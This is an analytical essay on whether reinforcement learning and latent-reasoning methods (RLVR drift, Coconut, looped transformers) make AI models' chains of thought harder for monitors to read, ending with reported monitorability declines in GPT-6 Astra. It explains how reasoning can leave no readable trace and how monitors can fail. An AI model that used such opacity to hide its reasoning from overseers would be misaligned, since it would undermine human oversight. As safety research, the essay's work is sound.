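Nobody knows the human distribution, so nobody can calculate a real model's drift. The proofs only need the distribution to exist.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Drift here puts human text first, so it measures how much less likely the model is than people to write the texts that people write. The KL penalty in RLVR puts the model's outputs first, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls reverse KL. Suppose a model writes just as people do half of the time, and otherwise writes a kind of gibberish that people produce once in a million attempts. Its drift is only 0.69, because each ordinary text has become half as likely. The reverse divergence is 6.2, because it averages over the model's outputs, half of which are gibberish.

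A loss of variety also counts as drift. If people explain a problem in ten equally common ways, and a model uses one of them 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other nine, its drift is 3.8. By this measure, the repetitive model is much further from human language than the one that writes gibberish half the time, even though a reader could follow everything it writes. RLVR seems to narrow models in this way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that a model's outputs became more typical of the starting model during training, while the starting model's more varied solutions became less likely.

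### What each kind of training permits

The first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they imagine a model that always gives the right answer, but first writes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. They then mix this model with the starting model. If the mixture uses the imagined model 99.9% of the time, its expected reward is at least as high as the starting model's, but ordinary text is about 1,000 times less likely, which adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 to the drift. At 99.9999%, the increase is 13.8, and it grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100.

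This proves that the reward would not rule out such a model, but it doesn't show that training would ever find one, because the proof goes directly from the starting model to the strange mixture. A real model would first have to produce the strange reasoning and succeed with it. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a similarly small model earned extra reward for unreadable reasoning but never developed a form of it that was much use for solving mathematics problems. Sullivan and Koller accept that RLVR allows drift but does not necessarily cause it.

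The proof would also work for a model that writes plain English. If the imagined model always wrote the same perfectly clear solution to each problem, its drift would still grow without limit, because it would stop producing everything else that people write.

The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, provided each successive model predicts the training text at least as well as the one before. That text includes the reasoning, so a model that made ordinary reasoning extremely unlikely would predict the text badly.

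The limit is finite but can be too high to matter. It depends on how much rarer a human text can be in the training data than in human language generally. If some text is a million times rarer, the limit is at least about a million. By comparison, a model that wrote ordinary text only once in a million attempts would add just 13.8 to its drift. Fine-tuning also teaches a model any oddities in its examples, which may be how o3 acquired its loops. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular fine-tuning run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

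### Does limiting drift limit the reward?

According to the third theorem, for any cap on drift there is a looser cap that allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest reward would be certain of the right answer. People always have some chance of answering wrongly, so by this definition certainty means infinite drift. A model under any finite cap must stay slightly unsure, and loosening the cap lets it become a little surer.

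None of this requires the reasoning to change. Suppose people get the right answer 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do, in the same proportions, but makes fewer mistakes in its final answers. If its error rate is *e*, then

drift = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / (1 − *e*)) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / *e*)

| Model's error rate | Drift |
|---|---|
| 0.1, the same as people's | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
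| 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 |

The reasoning is equally readable in every row. But the model in the last row has drifted further than the one that writes gibberish half the time, only because it assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

The example also shows that a cap may reduce accuracy very little. A cap of 0.37 still allows 99.9% accuracy, so removing it could add at most 0.1 percentage points. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't shown how steep the trade-off is, and that a little drift may be enough for good results on some tasks. Their conclusion that developers must accept ever more drift to advance the most capable models is therefore much stronger than what they proved. If the cap applied only to the reasoning, the theorem would be false, because a model with human reasoning and perfect answers would earn the maximum reward with no drift.

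Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment on the third theorem, though they plan to run one. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) is closer to a practical test. It describes a method of training a model with several other models as listeners to its reasoning. The trained model scored 94.1 on average on a version of Emmons and colleagues' legibility test. Training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points from the baseline. The method also improved accuracy, but only with more than one listener. This suggests that developers can sometimes improve both the clarity of a model's reasoning and its answers.

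### The reply about changed meaning

Sullivan and Koller argue that a model that writes the same reasoning but gives different answers has still changed its language. This is their reply to the objection that the reasoning might not change at all. Their example is a problem so difficult that people nearly always get it wrong. If a model keeps writing the reasoning people write but starts to answer correctly, it is giving right answers after wrong arguments. Sullivan and Koller infer that the words of those arguments no longer mean what they used to.

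One of their own samples shows how this could look. Lily has made 50 friends, Amy has made 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. A Gemma model trained by RLVR correctly works out that Amy has 70. It then writes "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100" and adds 20 to reach 120, the right answer. The arithmetic makes sense if the 100 counts 50 friends for each of them and leaves out Amy's extra 20, but read literally, the sentence says that Lily has 100 friends.

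However, the reply leaves out an easier way to improve. People who usually fail at a problem sometimes solve it, and a model can learn to write their rare correct arguments more often. If people solve a problem 1% of the time and a model solves it 99% of the time, the model's drift is 4.5, even if it writes only arguments that people already use and every word keeps its meaning.

A right answer after a wrong argument can also mean that the model didn't rely on the argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found right answers after invalid reasoning in grade-school mathematics and cites similar results from maze planning and question answering.

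Reinforcement learning can make such mismatches more common. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model rewarded only for drawing a box around the right object in an image. During training, its share of correct boxes rose by 1.4 percentage points. The share of all cases in which it drew a correct box but named the wrong kind of object also rose, from 4.01% to 4.98%. These figures don't show whether the model was using the wrong word for the right object or finding the object without relying on the word. The comparison also used the category the model gave, not its full reasoning.

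Sullivan and Koller tested whether their models used their written reasoning. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question, and measured how much the probability of its original answer fell. In one RLVR training run with a Llama model, it fell by 0.69 on average. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, but this could be because the replacement contained the wrong numbers.

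The third theorem still doesn't hold up as a claim about readability, because the definition doesn't distinguish a change of meaning from a better choice of argument or greater confidence. The reply is correct, though, that meanings can change while the wording looks ordinary, as seems to have happened to "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning.

### Three small models on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller trained the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 (about 1 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They used either supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions or RLVR with a version of GRPO. They repeated each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

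To measure legibility, they adapted a method used on larger models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to. The readers didn't see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

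| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The legibility gap is the area between the readers' scores for the two methods across the ten cuts. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR produced less legible reasoning than fine-tuning, and the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions that solved about the same number of problems. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

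The samples Sullivan and Koller published are still easy for a person to read. In one, a groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. Llama writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100", then correctly calculates the discounted grooming price as $70. They call this drift because the model confuses the price of the dog with the price of the grooming. They acknowledge that their models' language never became as obscure as the worst examples from leading companies' models.

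It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from RLVR making the reasoning worse. Sullivan and Koller don't report how legible the models were before training, so the gap may instead come from fine-tuning making the reasoning clearer. The dataset's solutions are short and start calculating almost at once, while Llama's RLVR reasoning often begins by repeating facts from the question, such as the number of customers in a shop. Someone who has read half of such a text may have several facts but no results. The test therefore measures how early the reasoning reveals the answer, as well as how clearly it is written.

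Roytburg and colleagues checked for this problem, and their ranking of 12 models stayed broadly the same after they excluded the parts of each text that already contained the answer and after they adjusted for length. Running the same checks on the small models would show whether the gap reflects unclear language.

Model readers can also be a poor guide to what people can read. A reader with a billion parameters may misunderstand text that any adult could follow. Conversely, Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who compressed text until people couldn't read it and found that language models could still use it with little loss. A person should read at least a sample of the reasoning before anyone relies on these scores as a measure of human legibility.

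Another study on GSM8K, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then used GPT-4o to look for errors in its reasoning. On problems the model solved both before and after training, its reasoning was more often free of errors after training. This is weak evidence because GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. The study also measured logical errors, which can appear even in very clear prose. But the result fits the finding that RLVR did not make the larger Qwen model harder to follow.

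### Do new tasks cause drift?

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how much each had to learn. Before training, all three tended to answer a question and then invent and answer more. Since the reward depended on the last answer, a model could improve by stopping after the first. Learning to stop accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems before training, and RLVR roughly tripled Llama's accuracy and quadrupled Gemma's.

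They therefore propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If a model can already solve a task, RLVR can reinforce its existing solutions without changing its language, as RL's Razor would suggest. If the model has to find a new approach, nothing in the reward stops it from also finding new ways to use words. This would be bad for oversight, because drift would be greatest on the difficult problems that developers most want models to solve. Such problems also have few written solutions to use for fine-tuning.

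Three models are too few to test this hypothesis well. Qwen is the only one that didn't drift, but it also has more parameters, different pretraining and much higher accuracy than the others, any of which might explain the result.

Low accuracy is also poor evidence that a task is new to a model. If Llama had an 8% chance on every problem, it would solve 99.5% of them at least once in 64 attempts, the smaller of the two group sizes that Sullivan and Koller tried. The real share would be lower, because some problems are much harder than others. Even so, RLVR may have mostly reinforced solutions that Llama could already produce, as Wu and colleagues found for larger models. A better test would be to count the problems that the base model never solves in many attempts.

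*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that RLVR first strengthens choices that are already likely and can strengthen unlikely but promising ones after prolonged training. Sullivan and Koller trained for only one or two passes through the problems, which may have been too few for much new behaviour to appear.

The task was less familiar to Gemma than to Llama, yet Gemma drifted less, which fits the hypothesis poorly. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to learn much, so its weights changed less. This is plausible, since GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If so, a less familiar task could lead to either more drift or less, and the hypothesis needs to predict which.

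A cleaner experiment would train the same model on easy and hard problems. In the study of cross-lingual collapse, harder problems made Qwen switch from Korean, but to English, which it already handled well.

The kind of training data may matter as much as its difficulty. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* compared several model families and types of data, and found that monitorability can improve early in RLVR, but that this depends strongly on how varied the data is and whether it contains instruction-following examples, among other properties. Results from a single set of arithmetic problems may therefore not apply to other tasks.

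Larger models don't show a simple trade-off between skill and legibility either. Roytburg and colleagues tested how well 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models helped weaker models reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful chains, but the correlation was only −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

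### Does each run develop its own dialect?

Sullivan and Koller also replaced the outside readers with sister models, which had the same starting point and training method but a different random seed. Among the best versions of Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), RLVR sisters followed each other's reasoning less well than fine-tuned sisters did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each training run changed the model's language in a different direction. If so, a company couldn't rely on one model to monitor another just because both had learned from the same data.

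This would also favour unconstrained drift over efficient shorthand as an explanation of odd language like o3's.

However, the fine-tuned sisters had all learned to imitate the same written solutions, which would help them read each other. RLVR gave its models no shared text to imitate, so the RLVR sisters could be worse at reading each other even if none had developed a dialect.

The outside readers' results also count slightly against separate dialects. Their legibility gap was larger than the sisters' gap for both Llama (−0.24 against −0.17) and Gemma (−0.17 against −0.09), and this was also true when the versions had similar accuracy. If each run had developed its own dialect, sisters should have had no advantage over outsiders in reading RLVR reasoning. The sisters' smaller gap could mean that their language had changed in partly similar ways, but the two tests used different readers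 and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would have each model read its own partial reasoning and check whether it guesses the answer much more often than its sisters do.

Qwen's RLVR sister models followed each other much better than its fine-tuned sister models did (+0.56). This makes sense if RLVR mainly reinforced behaviors they all shared from pretraining. In that case, a sister model could be a good monitor.

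## Coconut: retraining a text model to reason without text

The small models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment still reasoned in words, even if they used them loosely. In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta retrained GPT-2, an early language model, to carry its reasoning forward as vectors instead of words. Their paper, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, calls the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". GPT-2 is tiny and long out of date, but the experiment and its successors measure how difficult it is to move a text-trained model to another medium.

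### What a token leaves out

As the first section explained, a token carries at most about 17 bits. In Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the vector used to produce each token has 5,120 numbers, which at 16 bits each could store 81,920 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much.

That ratio is a poor estimate of what the model loses, because the vector depends only on the text so far and the model's weights, so the same model could work it out again from the text. Later passes can also look back at the vectors of earlier ones, but only from a higher layer. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) explain that a model looking for the capital of the country where somebody was born may identify the country at such a late layer that too few remain to find the capital. They cite a study in which feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected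 up to 66% of such failures.

A wider channel helps only if the model puts useful information into it. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) examined "soft thinking", which feeds the model an average of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. QwQ-32B usually gave one token so much of the probability that the average was close to that token. The entropy of the weights was only 0.18 nats, about a quarter of a bit. Replacing the average with the most likely token hardly changed the model's internal vectors. When the probability was more spread out, it was often split between prepositions or punctuation marks. QwQ wasn't trained to use these averages, though, and a model that was might put more information into them.

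*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests that tokens, being discrete symbols, may also be more reliable than vectors and easier to correct. A written 7 is exactly 7 at every later step, whereas small errors in a vector can build up. The bit count doesn't measure this advantage.

### Replacing the written steps in stages

A language model normally turns the last vector from its top layer, called the hidden state, into a token, then looks up that token's vector to use as the next input. Coconut skips both steps and uses the hidden state as the next input. One special token switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to writing text. In the main experiments, Hao and colleagues fixed in advance how many hidden states the model used this way.

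They began with a model trained on written solutions and removed the steps in stages, from the beginning of each solution. One of their arithmetic problems concerns John, who lets his grass grow from 2 inches to 4 at half an inch a month and then pays $100 to have it cut. The question is how much he pays in a year. With two vectors for each missing step, the training looks like this:

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 300 |
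|---|---|
| Start | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 vectors; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 vectors; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 vectors; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Last | 6 vectors |

At every stage, training adjusts the model to predict the remaining text. The vectors have no target of their own, so they only have to make that text easier to predict and need not encode the missing steps.

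The table below gives GPT-2's accuracy on three tests, followed by the average number of tokens it generated. Coconut's counts include its six vectors.

| | GSM8K (arithmetic) | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 | 98.8%, 92.5 | 77.5%, 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 | 99.8%, 9.0 | 97.0%, 14.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 | 93.8%, 3.0 | 76.7%, 8.2 |

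On arithmetic, Coconut was about three times as fast as written reasoning, but its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower. It did best on ProsQA, which asks questions such as whether Tom is a "lempus" or a "scrompus", given a long list of rules about invented categories. Written reasoning was a weak baseline on this test, since it barely beat answering immediately. When reasoning in writing, the model often followed the wrong chain of categories and then made up a rule to get out of it. Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can represent several chains at once, so the model doesn't have to pick one early.

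Other researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports 34.2%, 99.9% and 96.3% for Coconut on the same three tests.

Hao and colleagues also tried larger models on GSM8K. Compared with answering immediately, Coconut raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0% to 31.7%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 42.2% to 43.6%. These gains were smaller than GPT-2's, which was almost 18 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that the larger models' extensive training on language may have made the change harder, which would be expected under the lock-in hypothesis. But the Llama models also made fewer passes through the training data and used only one vector for each missing step instead of two.

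### Do the vectors do the reasoning?

Hao and colleagues tested versions of Coconut with parts of the method missing.

| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the missing steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Vectors, but no stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

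On the logic tests, the training stages accounted for nearly all of the model's performance, and feeding back vectors added little. On arithmetic, the model scored ten points higher with vectors fed back than with blank tokens. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also uses blank tokens to check claims about how Coconut reasons. If a model with no feedback shows the same internal patterns, feedback can't explain them.

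Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with Coconut, then removed the vectors when testing them on ProsQA. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the model's leading candidate before the first vector, so the models seem to have solved the problem in a single pass and kept the answer through the remaining steps. Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of the task, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them.

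Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute part of this difference to pretraining, which teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because their small models still kept several options open after first learning to write out their reasoning, and deep, narrow models trained from scratch also made little use of their vectors. Still, the comparison suggests a subtle form of lock-in. A pretrained model's existing skills let it find an answer without the vectors, so it may never learn to use them.

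*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) follows this process during training, using 405 pairs of ProsQA problems. In the middle stages, Coconut's accuracy rose, but the model increasingly kept its original answer when the researchers intervened to point it towards a different one. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the conversion was going well.

Better training can reduce the problem. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) recommends reusing data from earlier stages in later ones, and initially training the model to predict only the next step so that it doesn't repeatedly see the final answer. Both changes were needed to stop the model from relying on the shortcut.

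Adding more vectors doesn't seem to help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut scored 32.65% with both six and 21 vectors, while its speedup over written reasoning fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. This is a serious weakness, because written reasoning usually improves when a model has room to write more.

### Moving the steps into the layers

If a model can solve problems without the written steps or the vectors, it must be reasoning inside its ordinary layers. Researchers call this internalised or implicit chain of thought. An earlier method of this kind gradually removes the written steps without replacing them. It reached 30% on GSM8K, not far behind Coconut.

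*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work on a simple task. For example, there might be 30 switches, of which a secret set of 16 matter, and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of those 16 are down. There are about 145 million possible sets. Earlier work proves that, for large versions of the task, the usual kind of training would need an impractical number of examples to learn the secret set from the answers alone.

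A model can learn the task if its training data includes the intermediate results. The 16 switches form eight pairs, whose results combine into four, then two, then one. Huang and colleagues first trained a four-layer model with all these results visible. They then hid the eight results for the pairs, then the four above them, then the two above those. The model's error jumped after each change, then soon fell back to almost zero. By the end, the model gave the right answer every time in a single pass, with each layer handling one level of the calculation.

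Under their theorem, a task with *k* relevant switches needs log₂ *k* such stages and the same number of layers. Removing one result at a time, as the earlier method did, would take 15 stages here instead of four.

The conversion would be harder for a real language model than it is in the proof. Huang and colleagues fixed most of the network in advance and assigned each layer its level, and few real problems divide so neatly. The number of layers also limits how much reasoning a model can internalise, so no curriculum could fit the thousand rounds of squaring from the first section into one pass. Internalisation can therefore remove short stretches of readable reasoning, but a model still needs text or feedback for long ones.

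### What the switch costs

A text model can't start reasoning in vectors on its own, and there are no examples of such reasoning to train it on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) fed a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters its own hidden states without retraining it, and it produced brackets and fragments of words. Coconut uses written solutions as training data instead, but these have to be divided into separate steps. When Özeren and Assenmacher removed a fixed number of tokens at a time, which could split a step, accuracy on GSM8K was 7.5%, compared with 17.9% when they removed whole steps.

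Feedback also makes training slower. In ordinary pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can learn to predict every word at the same time. But a vector the model feeds back doesn't exist until the previous pass produces it. With six vectors, Coconut needs seven passes, one after another, for each training example. If a model fed back a vector after every token of a 1,000-token text, exact training would take 1,000 passes in sequence instead of one.

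Tirosh and colleagues measured how much extra computation it takes to avoid this wait. A method called T²MLR approximates the feedback by running the model over the whole text 16 times. Trained on the same ten billion tokens, it used about 2.3 times as much computation as an ordinary transformer and predicted new text slightly better. But an ordinary transformer given the same amount of computation could train on more text, and it then did clearly better, with a perplexity of 18.0 against T²MLR's 19.9 (lower is better).

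Tirosh and colleagues' own method, LIFT, nearly eliminates this penalty. An existing text model, the teacher, predicts the most likely tokens at each point in the training text in advance. During training, LIFT receives a summary of these predictions along with each token, so it can still process the whole text at once. After training, it feeds back its own predictions instead. At one billion parameters, LIFT reached a perplexity of 18.8, compared with 19.2 for an ordinary transformer trained with the same computing budget on over 40% more text. The budget includes running the teacher but not training it, which a developer without a suitable teacher would also have to do.

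LIFT still writes a token at every step and passes the extra vector alongside it. This is more like running two internet protocols together than replacing one with the other. A monitor would still have text to read, but information could also travel from the top layer back to the bottom through the vector.

The last obstacle is an early loss of performance, which the lock-in argument depends on. Özeren and Assenmacher's Qwen model solved 22.0% of the problems in MATH500, a harder set than GSM8K, after fine-tuning on written solutions. After Coconut training on the same solutions, it solved 8.5%. The lower accuracy affects every answer the model gives, whereas retraining happens only once.

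### Does reinforcement learning make it cheaper?

Reinforcement learning already generates each attempt one step at a time, so feedback adds little delay. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* therefore suggests that latent reasoning becomes more attractive as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Suppose feedback makes pretraining 2.3 times as expensive, as with T²MLR, and leaves the cost of reinforcement learning unchanged. If a developer spends 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, feedback raises the total from 101 to 231, an increase of 129%. If each costs 100 units, the total rises from 200 to 330, an increase of 65%.

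But the usual methods don't work well on vectors. GRPO adjusts token probabilities, and hidden states don't have any probabilities to adjust. Coconut also always produces the same vectors for the same question, so GRPO has no alternatives to compare. Özeren and Assenmacher could apply GRPO only to the text that followed the vectors.

| MATH500 accuracy | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with written reasoning | 22.0% | 38.7% |
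| Qwen after Coconut training | 8.5% | 9.2% |

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the text model and the latent-reasoning model from 13.5 points to 29.5. The text model also learned to write longer solutions, while the latent-reasoning model could use only six vectors. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, because the medium with better training methods gains more from each round of investment. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) likewise reports that methods such as GRPO have brought no substantial gains in latent reasoning.

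You, Liu and colleagues (2026) later made some progress in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*. They create variation by randomly switching off parts of the network. They run each step several times, fit a bell curve to the resulting vectors, and use it to estimate how probable any one vector was. They also train the model to decide when to stop. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the method raised Coconut's average accuracy on three arithmetic tests from 22.3% to 25.0%, and that of CODI, a stronger latent method, from 54.6% to 55.0%. On GSM8K, the improved CODI model beat written reasoning by 1.2 points with about a quarter as many steps, but the written-reasoning model had learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

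Another approach adds noise to weighted averages of tokens, which gives the model different attempts to compare. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses this to train chains of hundreds of steps without any written solutions to copy. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) notes that the models had up to 8 billion parameters. They did best when trained with mixtures but reasoning in ordinary tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) presents a similar method as better than reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens, but warns that reasoning can deteriorate or become repetitive when a model processes unfamiliar mixtures.

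Growing budgets for reinforcement learning therefore make latent reasoning easier to try, but they also improve the text models it has to beat. So far, the improvement in text models seems to be the larger effect.

### The curriculum as a converter

Coconut's staged curriculum does part of the job of a converter between vectors and text. In the middle stages, the model learns to begin a solution in vectors and continue it in readable text. Hao and colleagues could stop the trained model after any number of vectors and have it write out the remaining steps. In one arithmetic problem, they also found intermediate results by converting the first vector into its most likely tokens.

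However, the method has no way to turn a full set of vectors back into a written argument. The curriculum mainly transfers skill from reasoning in text to reasoning in vectors. It is more like the Swedish buses with doors on both sides, which helped companies prepare for a single change, than the hoists that railways used every day at a break in gauge.

Coconut scored almost 20 percentage points higher on GSM8K with its staged training, which starts from written reasoning, than without it. Skill in written reasoning therefore makes English harder to beat, but it also helps in teaching a model the replacement. A developer with many good written solutions is better placed to convert a model to reasoning without text than one without them.

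Written solutions cover only problems that a person or model has already solved in writing, so the converted model has to go beyond its examples to gain an advantage over text. LIFT did this on a small scale, in a puzzle about tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. A two-layer LIFT model solved every 12-step sequence, while its teacher, an ordinary two-layer transformer, solved only 3%. The LIFT model failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on.

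In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, Hao said that Coconut would probably have done better at arithmetic if it had learned latent reasoning from the start. He doubted that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would adopt the approach soon, because they would have to heavily re-engineer systems they had already invested in. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, OpenAI has since made a different kind of redesign, which reuses a model's layers within each pass.

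## GPT-6 Astra and the reported use of recurrent depth

The Information reported on 1 September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had improved its forthcoming model with a technique that also makes the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Two days after The Information's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Researchers disagree about whether the technique contributed to this.

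### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. A 60-layer model that runs its whole stack twice does as many steps in sequence as a 120-layer model, but stores the weights of only 60 layers.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. It uses no more memory than a 22-layer model but needs almost twice the computation per token. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, because more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower.

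Coconut passes vectors from one reasoning step to the next in place of written tokens, and can do so for as long as the model reasons. A looped transformer completes its loops before each token and then writes the token as usual, so it still produces a chain of thought. Looping also slows training far less than Coconut's feedback does, because the model can learn from every position in a text at the same time.

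*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports that The Information compared Astra's design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. Geiping's team trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model called Huginn with an average of 32 loops, and found that it could make use of 64 when answering questions.

### Measuring the reasoning that leaves no text

Opaque serial depth is a way to compare these designs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind defined it in 2026 as the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an "interpretable bottleneck". Redwood Research has since proposed a precise version. The hard part is deciding what counts as a bottleneck. An English sentence clearly does and a Coconut vector clearly doesn't, but it's unclear whether a token in a private dialect does.

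Redwood Research counts text as a readable bottleneck only if the component writing it began from a pretraining prior, meaning it first learned to imitate text or other material that people can understand, such as code. The component must also use only tokens that got their meaning from that training, and developers must not repurpose those tokens to encode something else, such as the model's internal vectors. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed even if it makes the text illegible, so o3's odd vocabulary added no depth by this measure.

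This choice lets a developer work out a model's depth from its design before training starts, whereas legibility can only be tested afterwards. But two models with the same depth can differ greatly in legibility, so Redwood Research recommends using the measure alongside tests of monitorability.

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how the designs compare.

| Design | Layers stored | Layers run without readable text |
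|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary model, twice as deep | 120 | 120 |
| Looped model, 2 loops | 60 | 120 |
| Looped model, 32 loops | 60 | 1,920 |
| Coconut-style model, 1,000 vectors in a row | 60 | 60,000 |

"Layer" is a loose term, and new designs may not divide neatly into layers, so Redwood Research counts individual operations on two numbers at a time. For a standard transformer, this gives approximately

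depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Width is how many numbers each vector contains. The logarithms appear because adding up many numbers two at a time takes several rounds. With 8,192 numbers, for example, it takes 13. For a 60-layer model with that width and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Running the stack twice raises this to 10,320. (These figures are not comparable with the first section's count of 470 operations for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which treated each layer as only five operations.)

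No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure. Depth has grown slowly in these models, so Redwood Research considers doubling it through loops equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

### What OpenAI said about Astra's depth

Within hours of the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to this statement. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some. Pachocki promised more details of the design later.

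If the statement is accurate, Astra is very different from a scaled-up Coconut because it can't do thousands of passes' worth of reasoning before writing something down. It therefore still has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks.

However, OpenAI has not explained whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, information from earlier tokens can only move up through the layers. If a looped model's first loop could read what its last loop had produced for earlier tokens, results could move from the top of the model back to the bottom without appearing in the text, and depth would grow with the length of the answer. A limit on depth per token wouldn't prevent this. A short technical description from OpenAI would settle whether Astra works this way.

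### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer safety report, describes the tests behind this claim. In each test, Astra works on a task while another model, called the monitor, tries to work out something about Astra's behaviour. For example, the researchers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or all of these.

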